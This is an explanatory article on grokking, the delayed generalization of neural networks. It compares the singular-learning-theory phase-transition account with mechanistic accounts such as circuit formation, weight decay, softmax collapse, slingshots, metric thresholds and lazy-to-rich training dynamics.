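# Grokking and sudden jumps in training, explained without Bayesian phase transitions

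## What is grokking, and what does the Bayesian account say about it?

Grokking occurs when a neural network learns to reproduce its training examples early, does badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then becomes good at those too, without any change to the data or the training procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines grokking by the long delay and warns against applying the word to every late improvement. Engineers often stop training once performance on unseen examples stops improving, and at that point a network that would grok with more training looks as if it has failed.

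Researchers disagree about why the delay happens and why the improvement often looks abrupt. One account comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. In this account, the change is a phase transition, loosely like water freezing. Many machine-learning researchers point instead to the mechanics of training: circuits that form gradually, weights that shrink, internal features that start to change late, unstable optimizers, or a scoring rule that hides slow progress.

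A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training data are the examples used to set the weights. Test data, or validation data, are examples that researchers hold back to see how the network handles new cases. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are and counts confident mistakes heavily. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's highest-scoring answer is correct. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants, such as Adam, use a batch of examples to calculate a small change to the weights that would lower the loss, then make that change. Each such change is a step. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, a measure of their overall size. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step.

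Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data. A memorizing solution fits only those examples, while a generalizing solution also gives correct answers on unseen ones.

### The original experiment

The name "grokking" comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), although *To Grok Grokking* (2026) credits Blanc and colleagues with an earlier observation of generalization long after overfitting. Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of binary operations. Each row and column has a symbol, and each cell holds the result of combining its row's symbol with its column's. The network trains on some of the cells and has to fill in the rest. It receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits, so it can learn how 12 relates to 13 only from the equations they appear in.

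Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number from 0 to 96 that leaves remainder x when you multiply it by y and divide by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and they trained the network on half of them. The network was a tiny transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

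Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so by that measure the network was getting worse on unseen equations during that period.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a different table, which shows the result of performing one reordering of five objects after another, for all 120 possible reorderings. When the network trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% more of the data raised the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. These increases compound, so a difference of a few percentage points can make the delay much longer. The time to fit the training data changed little, staying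 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together, with little delay between them.

Grokking therefore happens only under fairly narrow conditions. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks on strings of ones and zeros and found that grokking disappears when the model size, weight decay or amount of data is wrong.

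The division run that gave grokking its name used Adam with no weight decay. Power and colleagues chose this setup to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In a comparison of training methods on the reordering task, however, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed relative to most of the alternatives. An explanation that rests on weight decay alone may be right about many later experiments, but it doesn't cover the original division run.

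### Learning as a shifting distribution

SLT starts from a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas SGD follows a single setting along a path. The learner revises its probabilities as examples arrive, and the revised distribution is called the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss per example. Because n multiplies the loss, even a small difference in average loss makes one setting far more probable than another once there are enough examples.

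In classical statistics, the posterior then narrows into a bell shape around one best setting of the parameters. That result assumes that different parameters give different models, which isn't true of neural networks. In a network with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the network's behavior. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT to handle such models.

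Symmetries like the ReLU one exist everywhere in the network, so they don't distinguish one solution from another. The theory is interesting because some solutions have much more slack than others. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures that slack. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the volume of the set of weights near a solution at a local minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, in the simplest case in proportion to ε^λ.

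Two examples with two weights each show what the exponent does. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², an ordinary bowl, then λ = 1, and a sixteenfold cut in the tolerance cuts the area of acceptable weights sixteenfold. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which has long flat valleys, then λ = 1/4, and the same cut in tolerance only halves the area. A low LLC thus means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution is simple in the sense that it takes less precision to specify. In a regular model, the loss has no flat directions at its minimum, and λ is half the number of parameters. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives an intermediate case in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). A loss that looks like a sum of ten squares near its minimum has an LLC of 5. If only eight of the ten variables appear, the loss is flat in two directions and the LLC is 4.

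The LLC enters the posterior through the local free energy. For a region of weights around a solution, this is minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior mass before normalization, so the region with the lower free energy holds more of the probability. For large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region and log is the natural logarithm. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. The factor exp(−nL(w)) is negligible for weights whose loss lies much more than 1/n above the local minimum. The weights that count are therefore those within a tolerance of about 1/n, and by the definition of the LLC their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying this by exp(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

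### A worked switch

Suppose solution A's loss is 0.01 higher than solution B's and its LLC is 5 lower, so A fits slightly worse but is simpler. A's free energy minus B's is then 0.01n − 5 log n.

| Examples (n) | Penalty on A for worse fit, 0.01n | Penalty on B for complexity, 5 log n | More posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about equal |
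| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | B |

The penalties balance when n / log n = 5 / 0.01 = 500, at about n = 4,170. The changeover is quick because free energy is a logarithm, so a modest difference in free energy means a large ratio of probabilities. At 3,670 examples, A is about 77 times as probable as B, and at 4,670 examples, B is about 86 times as probable as A. A Bayesian phase transition is a switch of this kind, in which a different kind of solution comes to hold most of the posterior probability as the data grow.

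In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a very small network trained to compress six input features into two hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature's weights form an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows form regular polygons. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by about 0.021 and raises the LLC by 1.5. The formula predicted the switch at 601 examples, and when Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, they saw it between 600 and 700.

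That is good evidence that Bayesian phase transitions exist and that the formula can locate them. The prediction also needed a constant term for how strongly the prior penalizes each polygon's weights. Without it, the same arithmetic gives roughly 445 examples instead of 601. The figure of 4,170 in the example above ignores such constants, and a prediction that ignores them won't always be accurate in real cases.

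### Examples are not training steps

Here n is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. In the division run, n was 4,656 from start to finish, so the posterior did not change while the network went from memorizing to generalizing. The change near step 100,000 was therefore not a Bayesian phase transition in the sense just defined.

Proponents of SLT are generally clear about this. Chen and colleagues write that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training have no necessary connection, and they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon as the posterior does. They hypothesize a weaker link, that when training jumps between two solutions, there is also some number of examples at which the posterior would switch between the same two. Murfet calls the inference from posterior to training "not a theoretically justified step at this point", but says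 experiments can test it.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) offers a version of the account that fits grokking better, in which the data is held fixed. Memorizing and generalizing solutions both have a training loss near zero, so their nL terms almost cancel and the difference in λ log n determines which one the posterior favors. On this account, grokking is a move from a memorizing region with a higher LLC to a generalizing region with a lower one. The LLCs measured in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) have the same ordering. In the worked example, by contrast, more data moved the posterior toward the more complex solution. Cullen and colleagues justify the Bayesian approach by noting that the noise in SGD with a constant step size can make it behave roughly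 like a sampler from a version of the posterior, but they concede that a full theoretical connection remains open.

If anything, the delay looks stranger when the dataset is fixed. Suppose that in the division run the generalizing solution had an LLC 5 lower than the memorizing solution's, at equal training loss. With 4,656 examples, the formula would make the generalizing solution's posterior probability about 2 × 10¹⁸ times higher. That factor would be the same at step 1,000, when the network had memorized the table, as at step 1,000,000.

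### Three questions behind one curve

Disputes about grokking are easier to follow if we ask separately which solution is favored, how long the model takes to move to it, and why the test curve is steep. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) give a reason to separate these questions: fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and similar-looking curves can have different causes.

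SLT most directly addresses which solution is favored, and it predicts the one with lower free energy. Accounts built on weight norm instead predict the solution that fits the data with smaller weights, because weight decay pushes training toward it. Both can favor the same solution in a given network, so evidence that training ends in a low-LLC solution does not by itself count against the weight-norm account.

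The time to grok depends on the optimizer's path, and free energy may not predict it well. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts this time. It found a weak relation in the expected direction for modular addition and an inconclusive result in a second toy model. In Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model, the delay comes only from differences in learning speed. The weights on irrelevant features settle quickly and fit the training data, while the weight on the one informative feature grows slowly because its signal is weak. The delay appears even without weight decay.

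The jump in grokking looks steep partly because of how it is measured and plotted. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the top score, so that answer's score can rise relative to the others for thousands of steps before accuracy changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that metrics with such thresholds can create apparent jumps. Pearce and colleagues saw most of their network's weights change smoothly while its test performance improved sharply. Power and colleagues plotted training steps on a logarithmic scale, on which the climb from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is as wide as the stretch from step 100 to step 1,000. On an ordinary scale, that climb would take up about nine-tenths of the run.

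## Does anything change suddenly inside the network?

A steep accuracy curve is weak evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the network. A better test is to work out how the network computes its answers and track that mechanism through training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* for a single-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so each step was one epoch, or full pass through the data. The network fitted the training pairs early and got almost every other pair right after roughly 10,000 epochs.

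### How the network adds

The network had learned to add by rotation. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a clock face. To add b to a, you start at a and move the hand b places further, and a hand that passes 112 comes back to 0, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires. The network runs several such clocks at once. On the clock with frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand through k/113 of a circle, so the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The calculation has four steps:

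1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of w_k·a and w_k·b.
2. The middle of the network combines them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using trigonometric identities. To get the cosine of the sum, for example, it multiplies the two cosines and subtracts the product of the two sines.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
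4. The output layer adds these cosines across the clocks. The total is the candidate's score, called its logit.

The network needs several clocks because one clock barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands 112/113 of a turn away, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

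A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they deleted parts of the calculation and measured the loss. The loss rose considerably when they deleted any one of the key frequencies from the logits, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except the key frequencies. That fall is hard to explain if they had misread the algorithm, because they would then have deleted something the network needed. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method with other frequencies.

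### Progress before the jump

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could define two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that change gradually before its behavior jumps. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies contribute to the logits. It measures how well the unfinished circuit would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only those contributions. It measures how well the network can still do by memorization.

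| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, test loss hardly moved while the network relied more and more on its clocks, even for pairs it had already memorized. Test loss probably stayed high because the memorizing parts were still adding large, wrong scores on unseen pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removed those parts, leaving the circuit's scores to determine the answers. So the jump came after the generalizing circuit had formed.

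Some changes inside the network were still fast. The sum of squared weights fell gently during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and the weights concentrated quickly on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that circuits speed up their own formation. Each part of a circuit is of little use while the others are rough, so its gradient is small. As the parts improve, all their gradients grow, which would produce fast change without a discontinuity.

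Nobody could have computed either progress measure before the outcome was known, because the key frequencies differ between runs and Nanda and colleagues read them off the finished network. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when. Their evidence that progress was gradual is good, but it comes from one small task.

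In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason why training replaces a memorizing circuit with a generalizing one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each added example, while a generalizing circuit does not. The generalizing circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size, and weight decay shifts the network toward it. Generalization is delayed because that circuit is slower to learn.

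Experiments confirmed four predictions of this account. Memorizing circuits became less efficient as the dataset grew, while generalizing ones did not. Networks that had grokked went back to memorizing when training continued on a dataset well below the critical size ("ungrokking"), and the strength of weight decay made little difference to how far they fell back. Near the critical size, some networks improved late and only partially, in one case to 83% test accuracy. Ungrokking is evidence against the idea that grokking is just a lucky find after a long search, since the network would then have no reason to leave the better solution.

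### Slingshots

Those results come from networks trained with weight decay, but abrupt events do occur without it. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, a setup close to the original grokking experiment. After the network had fitted its training data, it went through a repeating cycle they named the slingshot, in which the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the weights then level off. The network's internal features hardly change while the weights grow, then change rapidly at the spike. Without explicit regularization (weight decay or another penalty on complexity), grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

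They then varied ε, a setting of Adam. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size plus ε. When gradients become tiny, the division magnifies them, and ε limits this magnification. At their learning rate of 0.001, the largest possible multiplier is 100,000 with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but only 100 with an ε of 10⁻⁵. With ε at 10⁻⁵, there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 updates. They also saw no slingshots with plain SGD, SGD with momentum or Adagrad (an older adaptive method).

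The ε experiment suggests that slingshots cause grokking, but it doesn't isolate them as the cause, because a large ε also shrinks every late update, which could prevent generalization by itself. With weight decay, many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without slingshots. Grokking also occurs under plain gradient descent, so slingshots can't be a general explanation of it.

### Rounding errors in the loss

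Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization, but those of Power and colleagues and of Thilak and colleagues did. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The softmax exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, their exponentials are too small to change the total. The probability of the correct answer then rounds to 1, the loss rounds to 0, and so does the gradient that would raise the correct logit further. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

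Networks drift toward collapse because, once they get every training answer right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to multiply all the logits by a constant. That makes the network more confident without changing any prediction. In tests on modular addition without regularization, generalization stopped when collapse began. It stopped earlier with less data and in 32-bit rather than 64-bit arithmetic. On small datasets, it stopped before test accuracy had improved at all.

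Prieto and colleagues then replaced the softmax with StableMax, a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive logits. Networks that had been stuck at chance now grokked without regularization, even though their weight norm rose substantially. A modified optimizer that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights also eliminated most of the delay. One transformer trained with it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

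This explains part of the conflict, because Power and colleagues trained on half of their division table, and a network with that much data is more likely to start generalizing before collapse. Prieto and colleagues left open how slingshots fit in. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains this. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on all the logits sum to zero. After collapse, the gradient on the correct logit is gone, but small gradients on the wrong ones remain. This imbalance builds up until the correct logit loses its large lead on some examples and its gradient reappears. By then Adam has adapted to gradients close to zero, so it makes an update about 50 times larger than the one before, and the loss jumps back to the level of random guessing.

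Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic made the slingshots disappear. In one modular division run, test accuracy stepped up with each spike and eventually reached 100%. So in 32-bit runs with Adam, collapse need not be permanent, because a slingshot can end it.

However, something other than collapse probably stopped Nanda and colleagues' unregularized run. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues used 64-bit precision to avoid these numerical problems, and in that format collapse requires a lead of about 37. More likely, the extra precision removed the slingshots, while Adam's updates still faded because, with ε at 10⁻⁸, they shrink once the lead passes about 18. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues could produce slingshots in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss. But nobody seems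 to have repeated their unregularized run while varying these factors separately, so I consider the conflict only mostly resolved.

Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss to avoid the rounding error, and the slingshots disappeared. Their results also suggest that slingshots are less useful than they seemed in 2022. On a task using a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a slingshot cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, whereas with the corrected loss accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. On addition modulo 31, with weight decay, slingshots slowed grokking. Barron and colleagues think slingshots help in networks like Thilak and colleagues' because those networks have a normalization step before the output layer. The spike enlarges the weights without changing the output, so later updates are smaller relative to the weights, much as if the learning rate had been lowered.

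So some grokking runs, possibly including the original one, do involve a sudden change inside the network. In these experiments, the change is triggered by the computer's arithmetic, which has no counterpart in the Bayesian formula.

### How much of a jump is scoring?

A jump can also come from the way researchers score a model. The main dispute about this concerns the "emergent abilities" of language models, skills that seem absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. Researchers usually plot these abilities against model size instead of training time, but the question about measurement is the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025) and that smoother metrics show smooth, predictable progress.

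Suppose a language model must produce a 20-token answer (tokens are the pieces of text it produces one at a time) and gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power. The model gets about 1% of answers right at a per-token accuracy of 0.80, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99, so the last four points of per-token accuracy raise the score more than the previous fifteen.

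This kind of compounding can't explain grokking in modular arithmetic, where the answer is a single token. Accuracy still depends on a threshold there, but Nanda and colleagues found that test loss, which has no threshold, also dropped suddenly.

Some jumps in language models also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams, by the probability they gave the correct choice and by the Brier score, a squared error between predicted probabilities and the truth. On both measures, as on accuracy, performance began to improve only once the models' general training loss had fallen below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It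 also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four increasing model sizes would fall below their threshold for emergence.

A jump that remains when the metric changes may still be partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting weights. On some tasks, runs of the same size split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't. The split appeared in loss as well as accuracy, so the choice of metric doesn't explain it. The share of successful runs changed continuously with size, so a researcher who trains only one model at each size can see a sudden jump when only the probability of success has changed.

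Two later papers look for jumps during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This agreement makes a scoring artifact less likely, but word length and vocabulary describe text, not the circuits that produce it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gets closer to a mechanism. It studied Pythia, a family of language models, at five sizes with ten random starts each. Abilities appeared sharply, and at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs, meaning which earlier tokens to draw on. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a claim of emergence as stronger when it passes checks of both metric and mechanism. The Pythia result is the best example here of the mechanism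 check.

At the other extreme, *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves that accuracy can jump while almost nothing else changes. Amir constructs a family of training runs under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Along this family, the delay before generalization grows without limit, while the time accuracy takes to climb from zero to one shrinks toward zero. The change in population risk (the average loss over all possible data, here squared error) during that climb also shrinks toward zero, and the model's internal features stay fixed throughout training.

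This is possible because an example counts as correct once its output crosses the decision boundary, and in Amir's construction the examples cross at nearly the same time. Suppose every target is +1, any positive output counts as correct, and all the outputs move from −0.01 to +0.01. Accuracy goes from 0 to 100%, but the squared error only falls from about 1.02 to 0.98. A leap in accuracy, even after a very long delay, therefore doesn't prove that there was a transition inside the network. In the modular addition runs, unlike in Amir's, the test loss also fell steeply. The clearest evidence of gradual change in those runs is the circuit, which had been forming for thousands of epochs by then.

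## What sets the length of the delay?

Free energy doesn't change while a network trains on a fixed dataset, so it can't explain why the generalizing circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network took about 8,000 epochs to form. To explain the length of the delay, researchers therefore look for something slow in training itself. The two main candidates are weights that take time to shrink and internal features that may barely change at first.

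### Waiting for the weights to shrink

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace the delay to the weight norm in *Omnigrok*. For each norm, they train the network while rescaling its weights back to that norm after every step. The reduced training loss is the lowest training loss the network reaches at that norm, and the reduced test loss is the test loss of the same weights.

The reduced training loss looks like an L when plotted against the weight norm. It starts high because a network whose weights are too small can't fit the data, then falls and stays near zero past a certain norm. The reduced test loss looks like a U. It is high at small norms for the same reason, and high again at large norms because large weights allow many solutions that fit only the training examples. Its minimum is near a norm w_c. Liu and colleagues present the U shape as a common finding, not a theorem.

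Suppose training starts at a norm w₀ well above w_c. The network quickly reaches nearby weights that fit the training data. The training loss is almost flat there, so weight decay does most of the remaining work. It shrinks the norm at a rate proportional to the norm itself, which gives w(t) = w₀ exp(−γt), where γ is the strength of the decay. Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

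t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

If the network starts at twice w_c, the delay is about 23 time units at γ = 0.03 and 0.7 at γ = 1. In AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, one time unit is 1/(learning rate) training steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the delays are about 23,000 and 700 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small "student" network on 100 examples to copy a "teacher" network of the same shape with random weights. Students that started at half the usual weight scale generalized quickly whatever the weight decay, γ. Those that started at twice the usual scale failed to generalize without weight decay, grokked at γ = 0.03 and generalized faster at γ = 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on γ, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

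They also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalize without delay. They did this by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. The 1/γ relation held there for γ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, so something besides weight decay was also contributing. On a dataset of molecules, a network with enlarged initial weights improved late even without weight decay, although the formula gives an infinite delay in that case.

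Explaining the delay in modular arithmetic requires a further assumption, because networks grok on it from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues propose that w_c depends on how the network represents the numbers. The network needs much smaller weights to fit the table with a good representation than with a disorganized one, so an ordinary starting norm is too large for the good representation. In a transformer like Nanda and colleagues', the norm rose during memorization and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose together and grokking almost disappeared.

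### Waiting for the features to change

A small fixed norm could remove grokking for a different reason. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a large initial norm matters because it makes training lazy, meaning the network fits the data while its internal features barely change. Grokking happens when training becomes rich and the features change to suit the task.

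Lazy training has a precise description. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network's output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. In this linearized network, these sensitivities are fixed features, and training amounts to linear regression on them. What the network can learn depends on its kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output for x. Lazy training generalizes if the kernel links inputs that the task also links. Otherwise, the network can fit its training examples and learn little about other inputs.

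Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. They can therefore vary laziness without changing the initial norm.

The main example is a regression task in which each input is a list of D random numbers and the target is half the square of a weighted sum of them. The initial kernel strongly favors linear functions, which don't help fit this target. Regression with that kernel needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features can generalize from a number roughly proportional to D. Between those two amounts of data, the network can generalize only by changing its features.

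With a dataset of intermediate size, plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the network grokked while its weight norm rose. The test loss first increased while the network was fitting the data with a linear function, then fell once the weights began to line up with the target, after one or two thousand epochs. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a low enough α removed it. A poorer match between the initial features and the task also made grokking more pronounced, but it lowered the final test loss because the network had to learn better features.

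A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 also grokked under plain gradient descent, again with no weight decay and a rising norm. The shrinking-weights formula can't explain either case. Kumar and colleagues then took Nanda and colleagues' transformer, with its original optimizer and weight decay, and changed only α. At α = 0.15, the delay practically vanished. Changing α also removed the grokking that Liu and colleagues had induced on MNIST and in the student network, even with the enlarged initial weights left in place. This is good evidence that a large initial norm causes the delay at least partly through laziness.

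The 1/γ relation, however, doesn't favor either explanation. Weight decay also changes the kernel, at a rate proportional to γ, so stronger weight decay ends lazy training sooner. In one test, Kumar and colleagues eliminated grokking by raising weight decay from 1 to 5, then restored it by raising α from 0.5 to 1.4. Lyu and colleagues combined the two accounts in a proof that a network with initial scale α and a small weight decay λ leaves its kernel solution after a time of order (log α)/λ, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) recount in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. This is nearly the formula in *Omnigrok*, but it describes a transition from lazy to rich training.

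The lazy-to-rich account fits the regression task better than it fits the transformer. The transformer's loss diverged from its linearized version's loss early in training, but the network still grokked late. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the lazy-to-rich transition a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism.

### Proofs for modular addition

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that lazy training generalizes poorly on modular addition unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of the p² pairs, however large p is. Below that fraction, the expected squared loss over the whole table is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. This is because the network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so training on the real table is exactly as hard as training on one with its symbols shuffled. A kernel fixed in advance would have to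 work for all the shuffled tables at once.

Networks outside the lazy regime can generalize from far fewer pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that a two-layer network generalizes from roughly p^(5/3) pairs if it fits them with a large margin relative to its largest single weight. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. The required share of the table halves each time p grows eightfold. So the size of the weights still matters in the rich regime, but the relevant measure here is the largest weight instead of the weight norm.

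The first theorem concerns squared loss, which can be high even when a network gives most correct answers the top score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave the corresponding result for classification errors open. The theorems compare the two regimes but do not give the time a network needs to pass from one to the other. The evidence on timing comes from their experiments, in which the kernel changed very little before the networks fitted the training data and a great deal afterwards.

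A network may take a while to use its features after they have become useful. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31, using an optimizer that takes steps of fixed length. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals they also fitted a separate output layer to the network's current features, using only the training pairs. That layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Some of the delay in these runs was therefore the time the network's own output layer took to learn to use the features.

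### Holding the norm fixed

The most direct test of the weight-norm account is to hold the norm fixed. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, ran this test on modular addition with a two-layer network, AdamW and a weight decay of 1. They first let the networks train freely. On addition modulo 59, the norm was always close to 55 when test accuracy reached 90%, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. They then retrained from the same starting weights, but after memorization they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value of about 55.

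| Held norm, relative to the norm at grokking in free training | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The last figure is slightly too low because a few runs had not grokked within the limit of 30,000 steps. In longer runs at that relative norm, every network grokked. Up to a relative norm of about 1.25, the time grew exponentially with the norm, and a 10% higher norm roughly doubled it. The same growth rate fitted four sizes of addition table. Networks grokked at every norm except for addition modulo 31 at a relative norm of 0.85, where the network memorized the training pairs but did not generalize in the time allowed.

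This exponential is consistent with the logarithm in *Omnigrok* because they describe different experiments. In free training, starting with a 10% larger weight norm adds only ln(1.1)/γ to the delay, or about 95 steps at these settings, because weight decay soon removes the excess. Truong and colleagues found that rescaling the weights once and then letting them train freely changed the time to grok by no more than about 15%. But their result is evidence against treating w_c as a threshold the network must reach. Part of the U-shaped test curve may come from large-norm runs that would have grokked with more training.

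The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the norm from that of lazy training. In a network without normalization, larger weights generally produce larger outputs, and in Kumar and colleagues' account, a larger output scale makes training lazy. LayerNorm rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so the size of most of the weights no longer affects the size of the output. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, holding any one group of weights above its usual size at most doubled the delay. Without LayerNorm, the exponential relation returned, with an exponent about twice as large as before. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm controls the timing when it sets the scale of the network's function, a much narrower claim than their title suggests.

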